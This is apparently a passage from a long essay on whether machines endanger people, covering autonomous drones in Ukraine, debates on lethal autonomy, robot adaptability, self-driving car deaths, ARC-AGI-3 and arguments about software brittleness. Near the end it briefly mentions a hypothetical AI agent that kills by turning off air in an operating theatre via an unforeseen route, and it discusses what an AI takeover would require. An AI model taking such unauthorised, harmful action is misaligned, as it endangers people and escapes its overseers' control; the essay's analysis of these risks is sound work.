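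The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says it is unlikely to, because government rules forbid using AI in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy may have a commercial interest in such claims, since officials have been discussing with arms companies whether to relax those rules. He now runs another drone company, Aero Center, which had no part in the test, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*.

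On the other hand, he was admitting to something his own government prohibits, and he described a modest result from a test the army never repeated. The claim is plausible, and every step he described was technically possible by 2024, but it rests on one man's account of what other people did.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front, hit a wall and exploded. The attack killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, later died of their wounds, according to the Ukrainian report *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*.

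The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had chosen its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site, lists the evidence that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators gave the newspaper. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six drones, none of which was sending radio signals. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside such drones. Its contents were unencrypted, so the investigators could read the stored pictures of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of object to attack.

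The Ukrainians concluded from this that an operator had sent the drone to that petrol station, and that it was meant to choose its own target there, probably a propane tank.

A missing antenna is weak evidence on its own that a drone chose its own target because, as Rzeczpospolita points out, a drone can follow a fixed route to a fixed point. A list of objects to recognise is also weak evidence on its own, since drones that lock on to a target marked by their pilot use object detectors too. The two together are much stronger evidence, because without an antenna no pilot could have marked a target during the flight, and a drone on a fixed route would not need to recognise a propane tank.

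It is less clear whether this evidence comes from the drone that killed people. The reporters saw two other drones, which had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the Times did not show the wreckage of the fatal one. In *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, Yildirim (2026) writes that officials recovered the computer from the fatal drone's debris, but The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* places the computers in the wreckage of other drones. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but the photographs do not show what the computer decided.

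Russia has not acknowledged the attack, and everyone who examined the code works for or with Russia's enemy. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. Rzeczpospolita includes the condition that the findings hold up, but The Insider does not. The deaths are certain, and the drone probably chose its own target, but nobody independent has confirmed that it did.

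Even if the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, the drone did not choose the three people it killed. They died because someone decided to attack a petrol station in a city, the drone chose a target automatically, and it then failed to get around a building on its way to that target.

Ukraine is testing similar weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died. His account seems to conflict with the official rule against using AI in the final stage, unless the government has made an exception for tests.

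### Could a machine behave better than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that armed machines might one day follow the laws of war better than people do. A robot does not panic or want revenge for a dead friend. It does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target, even if the delay gets it destroyed. It could also record and report crimes by the soldiers around it.

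Arkin compared machines with real soldiers rather than ideal ones. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, about a tenth of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, and fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a separate program that would check each planned attack against a set of rules and an estimate of civilian harm, and block any that failed.

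Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, replied in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that no one could write the rules such a program would need. The law defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants, and a programmer cannot turn that definition into a test that a machine could apply to camera images. A commander must also weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military gain, and there is no agreed way to measure both on the same scale.

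How well a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians depends largely on whether the task requires only better vision or also an understanding of the situation. Object detectors have improved greatly since 2012, and a better camera and more training examples could help them distinguish a farmer with an irrigation pipe from a guerrilla with a rocket launcher. These improvements help less with recognizing that a farmer is carrying a rifle to protect his sheep, which a soldier might infer from seeing the sheep.

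The ICRC makes a different objection, which would apply even to a very good detector. The law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful. Someone who releases an autonomous weapon does not know what it will strike, so they would have to judge in advance every strike it might make, wherever and whenever it is active. That may be possible for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles at sea, but it is much harder in a town, where people come and go.

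A gunner who shells a wood, like someone who launches an autonomous weapon, does not know exactly who will be hit. But the gunner knows where and roughly when the shell will land, and can stop firing if an ambulance appears. The ICRC therefore accepts some autonomous weapons, but wants them supervised and wants limits on what they target and on where and how long they operate. It would ban those that behave unpredictably and those that target people.

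Arkin and the ICRC are partly answering different questions. Arkin's is whether humans or machines would kill fewer civilians, while the ICRC is concerned with who has to make the decision. No good data exist on Arkin's question. It is unclear how well Kokhanovskyy's drones chose targets compared with human pilots, according to Ars Technica, as summarised in UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*.

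The drones in Ukraine are also very different from the robots Arkin had in mind. Their makers and investigators say they carry cheap computers, and nothing suggests that they have an ethical governor. They also do not monitor anyone's conduct, since a drone that explodes with no radio link leaves few records. Arkin himself supported a moratorium until machines could meet the legal standard.

### The Geneva conference

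Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision that all the others want. They hold a review conference every five years, and the latest began in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations wanted the conference to give negotiators one year to write a binding agreement. The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker result. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument on how the laws of war apply to these weapons, and will recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding, according to the Turkish broadcaster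 A News.

Activists blamed Russia most, and also the United States, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Governments that oppose a treaty argue that existing law is enough. The ICRC agrees that existing law applies and already forbids weapons that nobody can reliably direct at a military target, but it wants a treaty to say what that means in practice.

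Supporters of a treaty could take it to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block it. In October, 163 states had backed a call there to negotiate an instrument. Governments that wanted a ban on landmines did something similar, negotiating the 1997 treaty outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave. A treaty on autonomous weapons might have the same weakness if the countries that build most of them stayed out.

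### What these weapons can do without

People aim an autonomous weapon by deciding where to release it and what it should look for, which makes it lethal. The weapon needs no motive of its own because the people who launch it have one, so it can kill without our evolutionary reasons for war, which one of Schneier's readers thought machines would need to turn violent.

It does not need the abilities that sceptics found missing in 2005 either. The drones that Kokhanovskyy described did not need to tell a guerrilla from a farmer, because whoever sent them had accepted that anyone in the area might die. Clumsiness did not protect anyone in Zaporizhzhia, and a short battery life hardly matters in a drone that flies for ten minutes and then explodes.

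People still have to make the task simple enough for the weapon. In September 2026, a Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it, but it relied on a map that a person had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

If each drone needs a remote pilot, an army can attack with only as many drones at once as it has pilots. According to RBC-Ukraine, Kokhanovskyy's company is building an air defence battery in which two people would run 64 interceptor drones, with an operator giving the final order for each interception. If an army stopped requiring that order, the number of drones it could send would depend mainly on how many it could afford.

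## Adapting to unfamiliar situations

The drones in Ukraine needed little ability to adapt, but most of the advice people traded in 2005 was about machines that would have to hunt a person through a city and cope with whatever they met there. Wilson recommended hiding in a confusing place. One of Schneier's readers suggested that everyone wear a name tag saying "Hello, my name is Trixie", so that the robots would think there was only one human left.

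A situation is novel for a machine if it differs in some relevant way from everything its makers programmed it for or trained it on. A carpet thick enough to stop a Roomba's wheels may be novel for it, but a carpet in an unusual colour is not, because colour makes no difference to how a Roomba cleans.

A robot adapts when it changes what it does because of something it has just found out. Suppose a household robot has to take out the rubbish. It ties the bag when the bag is full because a programmer wrote a rule for full bags. If the bag is green and all the training pictures showed black ones, the robot will probably still recognise it, because the two look much alike. But if the bag splits on the stairs, the robot has to adapt. It must notice that carrying on will not get the rubbish outside, and then find a bucket.

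An observer often cannot tell whether a machine has adapted to a new situation or was trained on a very similar one, because companies rarely publish their training data. For example, a robot that fetches a bucket when a bag splits may be adapting, or its developers may have trained it on recordings of forty splitting bags.

Adaptation also goes together with autonomy. In *Machine Self-awareness* (Scientific American, 2010), the engineer Hod Lipson pointed out that the less people can foresee problems, the more they need machines to make their own decisions. A robot that waits for approval of every action can't act on a bad decision alone, but if a bag splits on the stairs while nobody is home, it can't deal with the problem until someone returns.

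### Chess pieces and teacups

People find chess hard and picking up a chess piece easy, but the reverse is true for computers. This contrast is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was "difficult or impossible" for a computer to match a one-year-old at moving, seeing and grasping. Science News Explores' *Easy for you, tough for a robot* gives the example of a robot that reaches for a knight and knocks down a row of pawns.

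Almost anyone can wash a greasy pan, but few people could write down how hard to press the sponge or when to turn the pan. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the American robot software company Physical Intelligence, explains this partly by evolution. Our ancestors had to handle objects every day and almost never had to do calculus, so we are very good at handling objects without knowing how we do it. A programmer cannot write code for a skill that nobody can describe, and the internet does not help much because people do not post instructions for moving an arm around a pan.

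The company concludes that Moravec's paradox comes from a shortage of data, and that robots will learn such skills once someone records enough examples. It has an interest in saying so, since its business is collecting those examples. But if it is right, the limit Moravec described is temporary.

The frame problem is about knowing which facts matter after an action. It began as a technical difficulty for programs that store facts as sentences and reason about them by logic. Suppose such a program stores the facts that a cup is red and that moving an object changes its position. After moving the cup into the garden, the program cannot conclude that the cup is still red, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. A programmer could write a rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties would require almost M × N rules.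 For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules, most of them trivial.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved this version. Their programs assume that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does, and can drop that assumption when an exception turns up.

Philosophers took up a wider version of the problem that is harder to settle. When a robot making tea takes a cup out of a cupboard, the cup moves but the room's temperature stays the same. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. The robot could recheck everything it knows after each movement, but this becomes hopeless once it knows as much as a person. If it updates only the facts that concern its goal, it may lose track of the spoon. Which facts matter also depends on the job. For a robot cleaning the cupboard,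 moving the cup matters because the robot can now reach the shelf underneath.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, argued that a machine could never rely on rules alone to decide what is relevant. Each rule has to specify the context in which it applies, so the machine needs another rule to recognise that context, and so on. Others replied that people often overlook relevant things, as beginners at chess do, and still manage. That is a fair point about how good a machine needs to be, but it does not explain how people judge relevance correctly as often as they do.

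Brooks's insect-like robots keep no list of facts, so they have nothing to update. Dreyfus said that they "finesse rather than solve" the problem, and the Roomba supports his view, since it has no record of the spoon that could become outdated.

### An argument from confusion

Nobody on Slashdot or Schneier's blog set out a formal argument, but many of the tips assume something like this:

1. The world keeps producing novel situations.
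2. Machines fail in novel situations.
3. People can always create more of them.
4. Therefore machines cannot be a lasting threat to people.

Novel situations keep arising, but much more often in some places than in others. A welding arm in a fenced cell may go years without encountering one. People also arrange places to suit their machines, with fences, maps and painted lanes, and a driverless taxi company can choose which streets to serve.

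A machine is also less likely to meet a surprise on a short job. If surprises arrive at random, about once an hour, a drone on a ten-minute flight would meet none about 85% of the time (e^(−1/6)), while a robot on an eight-hour patrol would almost certainly meet several. Surprises therefore protect people less from a machine that has to work only once than from one that has to keep working for years.

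The claim that machines fail in novel situations is easier to test, and people have been testing it in public since 2004.

### The Mojave Desert, 2004 and 2005

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross the Mojave Desert in less than ten hours. On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles attempted a 142-mile course. The best covered about seven miles. One hit a fence, another went into reverse after reaching some sagebrush, and some did not move, according to DARPA's report to Congress (2006).

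Weiner (2005), in *A New Model Army Soldier Rolls Closer to the Battlefield*, cited this race as a reason to doubt the Army's timetable for robot soldiers. A more hopeful Army research official told him that within ten years convoys of robots should be able to find their way through deep woods or dense cities. That prediction was wrong, but the race was also out of date as evidence less than eight months after the article was published.

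On 8 October 2005 DARPA held the race again, over 132 miles and for $2 million. This time 23 vehicles started and five finished. *Stanford takes first in off-road robot competition* (2005) lists the times. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, took 6 hours 53 minutes. Two vehicles from Carnegie Mellon took 7:04 and 7:14, and one entered by an insurance company took 7:30. A large truck called TerraMax took 12:51, which was over the time limit. All but two vehicles went farther than the best one had gone in 2004.

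The course was only partly unfamiliar. DARPA closed the area to the teams in July and kept the exact route secret until two hours before the start. It then gave each team a file of 2,935 points along the route, with the width of the course and a speed limit for each stretch. Each vehicle had to find drivable ground within this corridor, but did not have to choose its own route.

*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes how the winning software did this. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary pickup truck could physically manage the course, so Stanford treated the race as a software problem.

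Five lasers on Stanley's roof measured the height of the ground ahead. The program could mark an obstacle wherever two nearby points differed in height by more than about 15 centimetres. But the lasers pointed as far as 30 metres ahead, where an error of half a degree in the car's estimate of its own tilt shifts a point by about 26 centimetres. A bump in the road could therefore make the program mark an obstacle where there was none. This simple test marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked.

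The team noticed that these errors grew with the time between the two measurements, because the tilt estimate drifts. They changed the test to allow for more error when more time had passed. They also had the program tune its own settings while a person drove the car over clear ground, treating the strip under the wheels as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles. The share of drivable ground wrongly marked as blocked fell to 0.002%.

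The lasers reached about 22 metres, which was enough for driving at 25 miles an hour but not at 35. To see farther, Stanley used a camera. As the car drove, its program recorded the colours of the patch of ground that the lasers had just found safe and looked for the same colours up to 70 metres ahead. When Stanley drove off pavement onto grass, the program learned to accept grass in less than a second. This is a very narrow kind of adaptation, because the car could learn only what safe ground looked like. The team estimated that without the camera, Stanley would have finished in about 7 hours 5 minutes and perhaps lost.

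Much of the improvement came from testing. In December 2004 a person had to take over about once a mile, but by July 2005 only once every 20 miles. The vehicle drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a serious failure.

Stanley still made mistakes in the race. Its laser data stalled repeatedly, it detected obstacles that did not exist, and it swerved on an open, empty lake bed. It could not tell tall grass from rocks. It also could not drive in traffic, and when it caught up with a slower robot, DARPA stopped that robot so that Stanley could pass. The second race shows that even a humiliating failure may be very weak evidence of what machines will do nineteen months later, but it does not show that machines had learned to handle novel situations in general.

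### Robots in a pretend disaster, 2015

Ten years later, DARPA set a much harder test. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, it asked teams to build robots that could drive to a damaged building, open a door, turn a valve, use a drill, cross rubble and climb stairs. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks that a person could probably do in under ten minutes (Markoff, 2015, *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*).

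Human operators guided the robots over a radio link that DARPA sometimes made extremely slow. "Without the person, these machines could hardly do anything at all," said Gill Pratt, who ran the contest. Brooks told Markoff that cheaper robots tend to have more autonomy, and compared the Roomba, which cleans alone, with the PackBot, which costs more and needs a person to steer it. Cheaper robots tend to be more autonomous because people give them easy jobs.

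Three teams earned all eight points, and a team from the South Korean university KAIST won with a time of 44:28, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *South Korean team wins $2 million to design robots for humanitarian aid*. Its robot could kneel and roll on wheels, because its designer did not trust walking. "One single thing goes wrong, the result is catastrophic," he told IEEE Spectrum. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) reports that even this robot froze for several minutes in front of a closed door during its winning run.

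Several of the teams later compared their experiences. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell. No robot held the stair rail or put a hand on a wall to steady itself. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again.

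A slightly longer drill bit is hardly a new situation, and a person might not even notice it. So the robots of 2015 failed on a change too small to require real adaptation, which is about the best evidence there is for the views of the sceptics of 2005.

Each of the top six teams in the contest had a major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task or a long delay, and Atkeson and colleagues came to think that people were the main problem. Several of these researchers had entered a two-legged robot called WARNER, and Ackerman and Guizzo confirm in *DARPA Robotics Challenge* that it was the only top-scoring robot that neither fell nor needed a restart. Its team deliberately ran it slowly, and it came seventh.

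### Homes the robots had never seen

A robot that works in homes has to handle rooms that all differ, while a factory robot can practise on the same part all year. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence announced π0.5, a model that could control a wheeled robot with arms and clean up a kitchen or bedroom it had not encountered before. The model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, and outputs the robot's movements.

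Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot succeeded 50% to 80% of the time in homes it had not seen, depending on the task, according to TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), a summary of an interview with two of the founders. Earlier methods almost always failed unless developers collected training data in the same home. These are the company's own numbers and nobody independent has repeated the trials, but they are modest enough to be believable. According to the company's technical paper, the robot failed with unfamiliar drawer handles, its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it could open and close the same drawer several times.

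Google DeepMind had reported a similar improvement in 2023, when its RT-2 model succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar scenarios, compared with 32% for its predecessor. Those trials did not take place in people's homes, so comparing the two companies' figures does not show which robot performs better.

A robot with a 50% success rate on chores can still get most individual steps right, because a chore has many steps. If it gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, it finishes the whole chore only 60% of the time. The same arithmetic suggests that robots still need to improve a lot. According to TBPN Digest, the company is aiming for a success rate of 98% to 99% before it sells to households. To finish 98% of ten-step chores, a robot has to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. Even then, at one chore a day, it would fail about once every seven weeks.

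In December 2025 the company tested its robots on tasks that an outside roboticist had proposed as especially hard, including turning a sock inside out, using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and got 72% of the way through. For comparison, the company trained a standard model that had learned from pictures and text but not from robots. It completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through.

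The developers first trained the robot on each task, so this did not test how it handles unfamiliar ones. But they needed less than nine hours of recordings for most of the tasks, so a task that is new to a robot may become routine within a week. People still have to choose the task, record the examples and run the training.

Two of the tasks were impossible regardless of adaptation, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

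In March 2026 Physical Intelligence described a form of memory that lets its robots carry out tasks that take more than ten minutes. The company quoted a business partner as saying that each new model had worked clearly better at customers' sites, but the partner still had staff who stepped in remotely.

### A woman with a bicycle

Driverless cars have had far more practice than household robots. Their remaining problems are mostly with rare events, such as the one that led to Elaine Herzberg's death.

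On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing, when an Uber test car driving itself at about 44 miles an hour hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software had registered.

| Seconds before impact | What the software registered |
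|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object |
| 2.6 | A bicycle |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path |
| 0.2 | The same, and the car began to slow down |

The sensors worked, and the software detected something four seconds before the car had to start braking to stop in time. On a dry road, a car at that speed can stop in roughly 28 metres, a distance it covers in about a second and a half without braking.

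It failed because it misinterpreted what it detected. Uber's software could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crossing, so it gave Herzberg other labels. Each time the label changed, the program discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, she appeared to be stationary, so the program kept predicting that she was not about to enter the car's lane. This resembles the spoon in the teacup, because her earlier positions were still relevant after the label changed, but the program did not use them.

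When the program finally detected the danger, it waited one second before braking hard. Uber's engineers had added this delay because false alarms had made the car brake for nothing. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was in control. They were relying on the supervisor in the driver's seat, but she was watching a television programme on her phone. The investigators gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

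People cross roads away from crossings every day, but the designers of this software had not accounted for them, so Herzberg's crossing was a novel situation for it. A machine can therefore fail in situations that people find ordinary, and its users may not know that it can't handle them.

In a rare accident in San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi braked, but hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed a rule that its programmers had sensibly written for side impacts, which was to pull over. In doing so, the taxi dragged her about six metres.

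Machines sometimes handle unfamiliar situations by sending a request for help to a person. Staff can easily help a few machines at a time, but a single event can trigger many requests at once. When a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a stop sign, but many sent requests for the company's staff to confirm. There were so many requests that the replies came late, and cars stood still and blocked junctions.

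These failures are consistent with Waymo's low injury figures. Most driving is familiar, and a self-driving car removes the risk of a drunk or tired driver, so it can be safer on average even if it occasionally does something no human driver would. But confusion made Uber's and Cruise's cars more dangerous to the person in front of them, so these cases don't support the comfort that people took from such failures in 2005.

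### Games without instructions

Software has recently improved very quickly at solving unfamiliar problems, which is a different skill from handling unfamiliar objects. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released a test of this kind of problem-solving called ARC-AGI-3. The test grew out of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, in which a program saw a few solved examples and had to solve another of the same kind.

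ARC-AGI-3 uses small games on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules, the aim or what the controls do. The player has to press something, see what changes and form a guess. Later levels add new elements, so a guess that worked at first may need correcting. The score also depends on how many moves the player takes compared with people, so trying everything at random earns very little. People can solve all the games.

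When ARC Prize released the test, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% on another setup.

The setup is the program that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. A language model can work only from the text it currently has, and a long game produces a lot of text, so the setup also keeps, shortens or drops parts of the record. ARC Prize's standard setup does this in the same way for every company's model, while the other setup uses features that OpenAI designed for its own. Both setups used the same model, so the gap between the two scores comes from how they handled the record. Probably the model was able to work out many of the games it lost, but could not retain what it had discovered.

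62.7% is the right figure for comparing models, or September with March. The higher score better indicates what the product can do in a setup its makers have tailored to it, which is also how customers will use it.

ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for scoring, so a model cannot memorise them. But developers had almost six months to study the games it did publish and invent similar ones for training, so some of the improvement may come from recognising variants. Still, each game hides rules that the player has to work out, and these results are strong evidence that machines can discover rules nobody gave them.

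Neither score is evidence about physical action. In the games, a player has unlimited time, each button does the same thing every time, and a level can be restarted after a mistake. In the physical world, Uber's software had 5.6 seconds to react, a wet pan can slip, and a robot can't undo a fall down the stairs. In 2026, programs could solve nearly every unfamiliar game while robots could handle a sock successfully about half the time, so the gap that Moravec described in 1988 remained.

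### Can people keep inventing surprises?

People can create novel situations for machines, and some of the tricks are as silly as the ones on Schneier's blog. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could stop a driverless taxi from moving by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet.

Scharre's later book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a military example. Engineers working for DARPA spent six days training a robot to detect people by having marines walk around in front of it. They then challenged eight marines to reach the robot without it detecting them, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The robot had learned to detect people walking, and it failed to recognise marines who moved differently or disguised themselves. This lends some support to Wilson's advice about putting rocks in one's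 shoes.

But the argument depends on people being able to do this repeatedly, and that part is weaker. Once the engineers know about the box, they can film marines under boxes, add the pictures to the training data, and copy the new program to every robot. The marines then have to think of another trick, and most of the remaining tricks will be harder than somersaults. However, robots that run the same program share its blind spots, so a trick that fools one will fool all of them until the update arrives.

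People also have to find the trick in time. The marines knew that there was a robot, knew roughly how it worked and had the afternoon to experiment. The people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had none of these advantages. Herzberg unintentionally presented the software with a situation it could not handle, and the car it was driving killed her.

People can also be helpless, at least for a while, when a machine does something unfamiliar. The hospital in Yakima kept using a faulty radiation machine because nobody there had seen such a fault before.

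So people can keep creating novel situations, but each one protects them only for a limited time, and only if they know what they are facing. A machine that learned during the encounter, as the better players of ARC-AGI-3 do, would shorten that time from days to minutes. Robots that have to move among people and objects have so far shown they can do this only in narrow ways, such as Stanley learning the colour of grass.

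### Which dangers need adaptation

A machine can kill someone by accident because it fails to adapt, so the argument from confusion is also wrong to assume that a machine must adapt to be a threat. The vehicle that crushed Robert Williams could not respond to a man in a place where nobody was supposed to be, and better adaptation might have saved him. Each improvement in how machines handle unfamiliar situations should reduce the danger of such accidents, provided that people do not respond by putting the machines in riskier places.

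Autonomous weapons can work with very little ability to adapt, as landmines do, because people choose the setting when they place or launch them. Greater adaptability would let an army use them in more places, such as a town it could not map beforehand. It might also help the weapons avoid the wrong targets, if their owners wanted that.

Unauthorised action depends much more on adaptation. The imaginary AI agent that turned off the air in an operating theatre had to find a route that nobody had foreseen. An agent looks for such routes in text and code, where it can try something, see the result and try again, much as in the games, so its clumsiness at handling socks does not matter.

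Threatening humanity would take the most adaptability, unless people directed the machines and did the adapting for them. Machines acting for themselves would have to cope for years, both on computers and in the physical world, with billions of people trying to stop them, each able to do something unexpected. The robots that clean half of the kitchens they are shown are far from able to do this. But sceptics in 2005 could point to poor adaptability in all machines, and it is now mainly a weakness of robots.

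## Whether software can become good enough

In 2005, people also counted on bad software to keep them safe from machines. Schneier's readers mostly joked about it, but the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier had argued the idea in full five years earlier. If he was right, machines could not take over because nobody would be able to write the programs to run them.

### Saved by a Windows crash

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) responded to people who expected computers to overtake humanity, perhaps by about 2020. They relied on Moore's Law, the observation that the computing power available at a given price doubles about every year and a half. At that rate, it grows about a millionfold in thirty years.

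Lanier accepted that a cheap computer might be a million times faster within thirty years. He doubted that it would be much more capable, because software was not improving nearly as fast. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was far faster, but the job took all night.

He gave several reasons. Doubling the data often more than doubles the work. For example, a program that compares every file with every other makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 files and about two million for 2,000. Disks had also grown faster than the connections to them. Large programs fill up with old code that other programs depend on, and programmers in a hurry take shortcuts that make later changes harder.

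The underlying problem was what Lanier called brittleness: "Software breaks before it bends." One wrong character may keep a program from running at all, whereas a bridge usually stays up with one loose bolt. Larger programs contain more pieces that people wrote for different purposes and that must fit together exactly.

He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity just as superintelligent robots were about to consume it, and that the poor robots would beg people to reboot them. But he was serious in concluding that the faults that drive computer users crazy are "the best insurance our species has for long term survival".

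A software crash can protect people from a computer that is attacking them, but it harms people who rely on that computer. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not restart until a person went to each one and deleted a file. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

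Lanier also asked whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because of something inherent in software. If human error is the cause, a more careful programmer, possibly a machine improving its own code, could avoid the problem. If software itself is the cause, a machine would get stuck just as people do.

Lanier leaned towards the second answer, by analogy with evolution. Germs quickly become resistant to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Similarly, someone can quickly write a small program to run inside a web page, but it will look much like all the others. He suspected that anything able to change quickly can change only a little. The analogy, which he admitted was only metaphorical support, gives a reason to suspect a limit but doesn't show where it is.

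### Essence and accident

The software engineer Fred Brooks (not Rodney Brooks, the roboticist) had already given a more exact answer in *No Silver Bullet* (1986), which separated two kinds of difficulty in making software. Accidental difficulties come from the tools available at the time, not from mishaps (he took the word from Aristotle). Early programmers, for example, had to think in terms of bits and registers until high-level languages spared them most of that and made them at least five times as productive. Essential difficulties come from the problem the program has to solve, so better tools don't remove them.

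A better programming language can prevent typing errors in a payroll program, but someone still has to decide what the program should do when an employee changes tax code, falls ill and moves abroad in the same month.

Brooks thought software was harder in this respect than almost anything else people make. A tower block has hundreds of identical windows, but programmers merge identical parts of a program into one. A program twice as large therefore has many more different parts, and they interact. Software must also fit laws, habits and other programs that nobody designed with it in mind. People keep changing it because it is easier to change than a building. Nobody can draw a picture of a whole program the way an architect can draw a floor plan.

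Brooks reasoned that if accidental difficulties take up a share *a* of the time, removing all of them makes the work at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. If they take half the time, the work can become at most twice as fast. For it to become ten times as fast, they must take at least nine-tenths of the time. Brooks believed that most of the time already went on the essential part, so he predicted that no single invention would make software ten times better within a decade.

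He did not expect artificial intelligence to be an exception. "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it," he wrote. Even a mathematical proof can establish only that a program meets its specification, and writing the specification is the hardest part. Clients usually do not know what they want until they have tried a version of it.

On this view the difficulty is mostly in software itself, as Lanier suspected, but that is less comforting than Lanier made it sound. Brooks predicted how fast programming would improve and set no limit on how good programs could become. He expected many methods together, applied with discipline, to bring the tenfold gain that no single one would. His arithmetic also depends on the essential work staying as slow as it is when people do it. A machine that could both design and type a program would speed up the essential work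 too.

### Kurzweil's reply

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition, was one of the people Lanier criticised. Kurzweil (2001) replied to him in *One Half of an Argument*, and repeated and extended most of that reply in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

Kurzweil denied that complex software has to be brittle. Programs were landing aircraft and monitoring patients in intensive care with very few breakdowns, and he knew of no crash that automated landing software had caused. A later crash qualifies that claim. In February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam on autopilot when a faulty altimeter showed it already at ground level. The automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it would for a touchdown, and the crew noticed too late that the aircraft was losing speed. Nine people died. One such crash among a huge number of automated approaches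 still supports Kurzweil's general point. It also supports Brooks's, because the throttle worked as its designers had specified, and their specification did not adequately cover a faulty altimeter reading.

Kurzweil also thought Lanier was being nostalgic, and that anyone who believed old software was better should try using it. In 1985, speech recognition software cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training on the user's voice. By 2001, a $50 package had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training.

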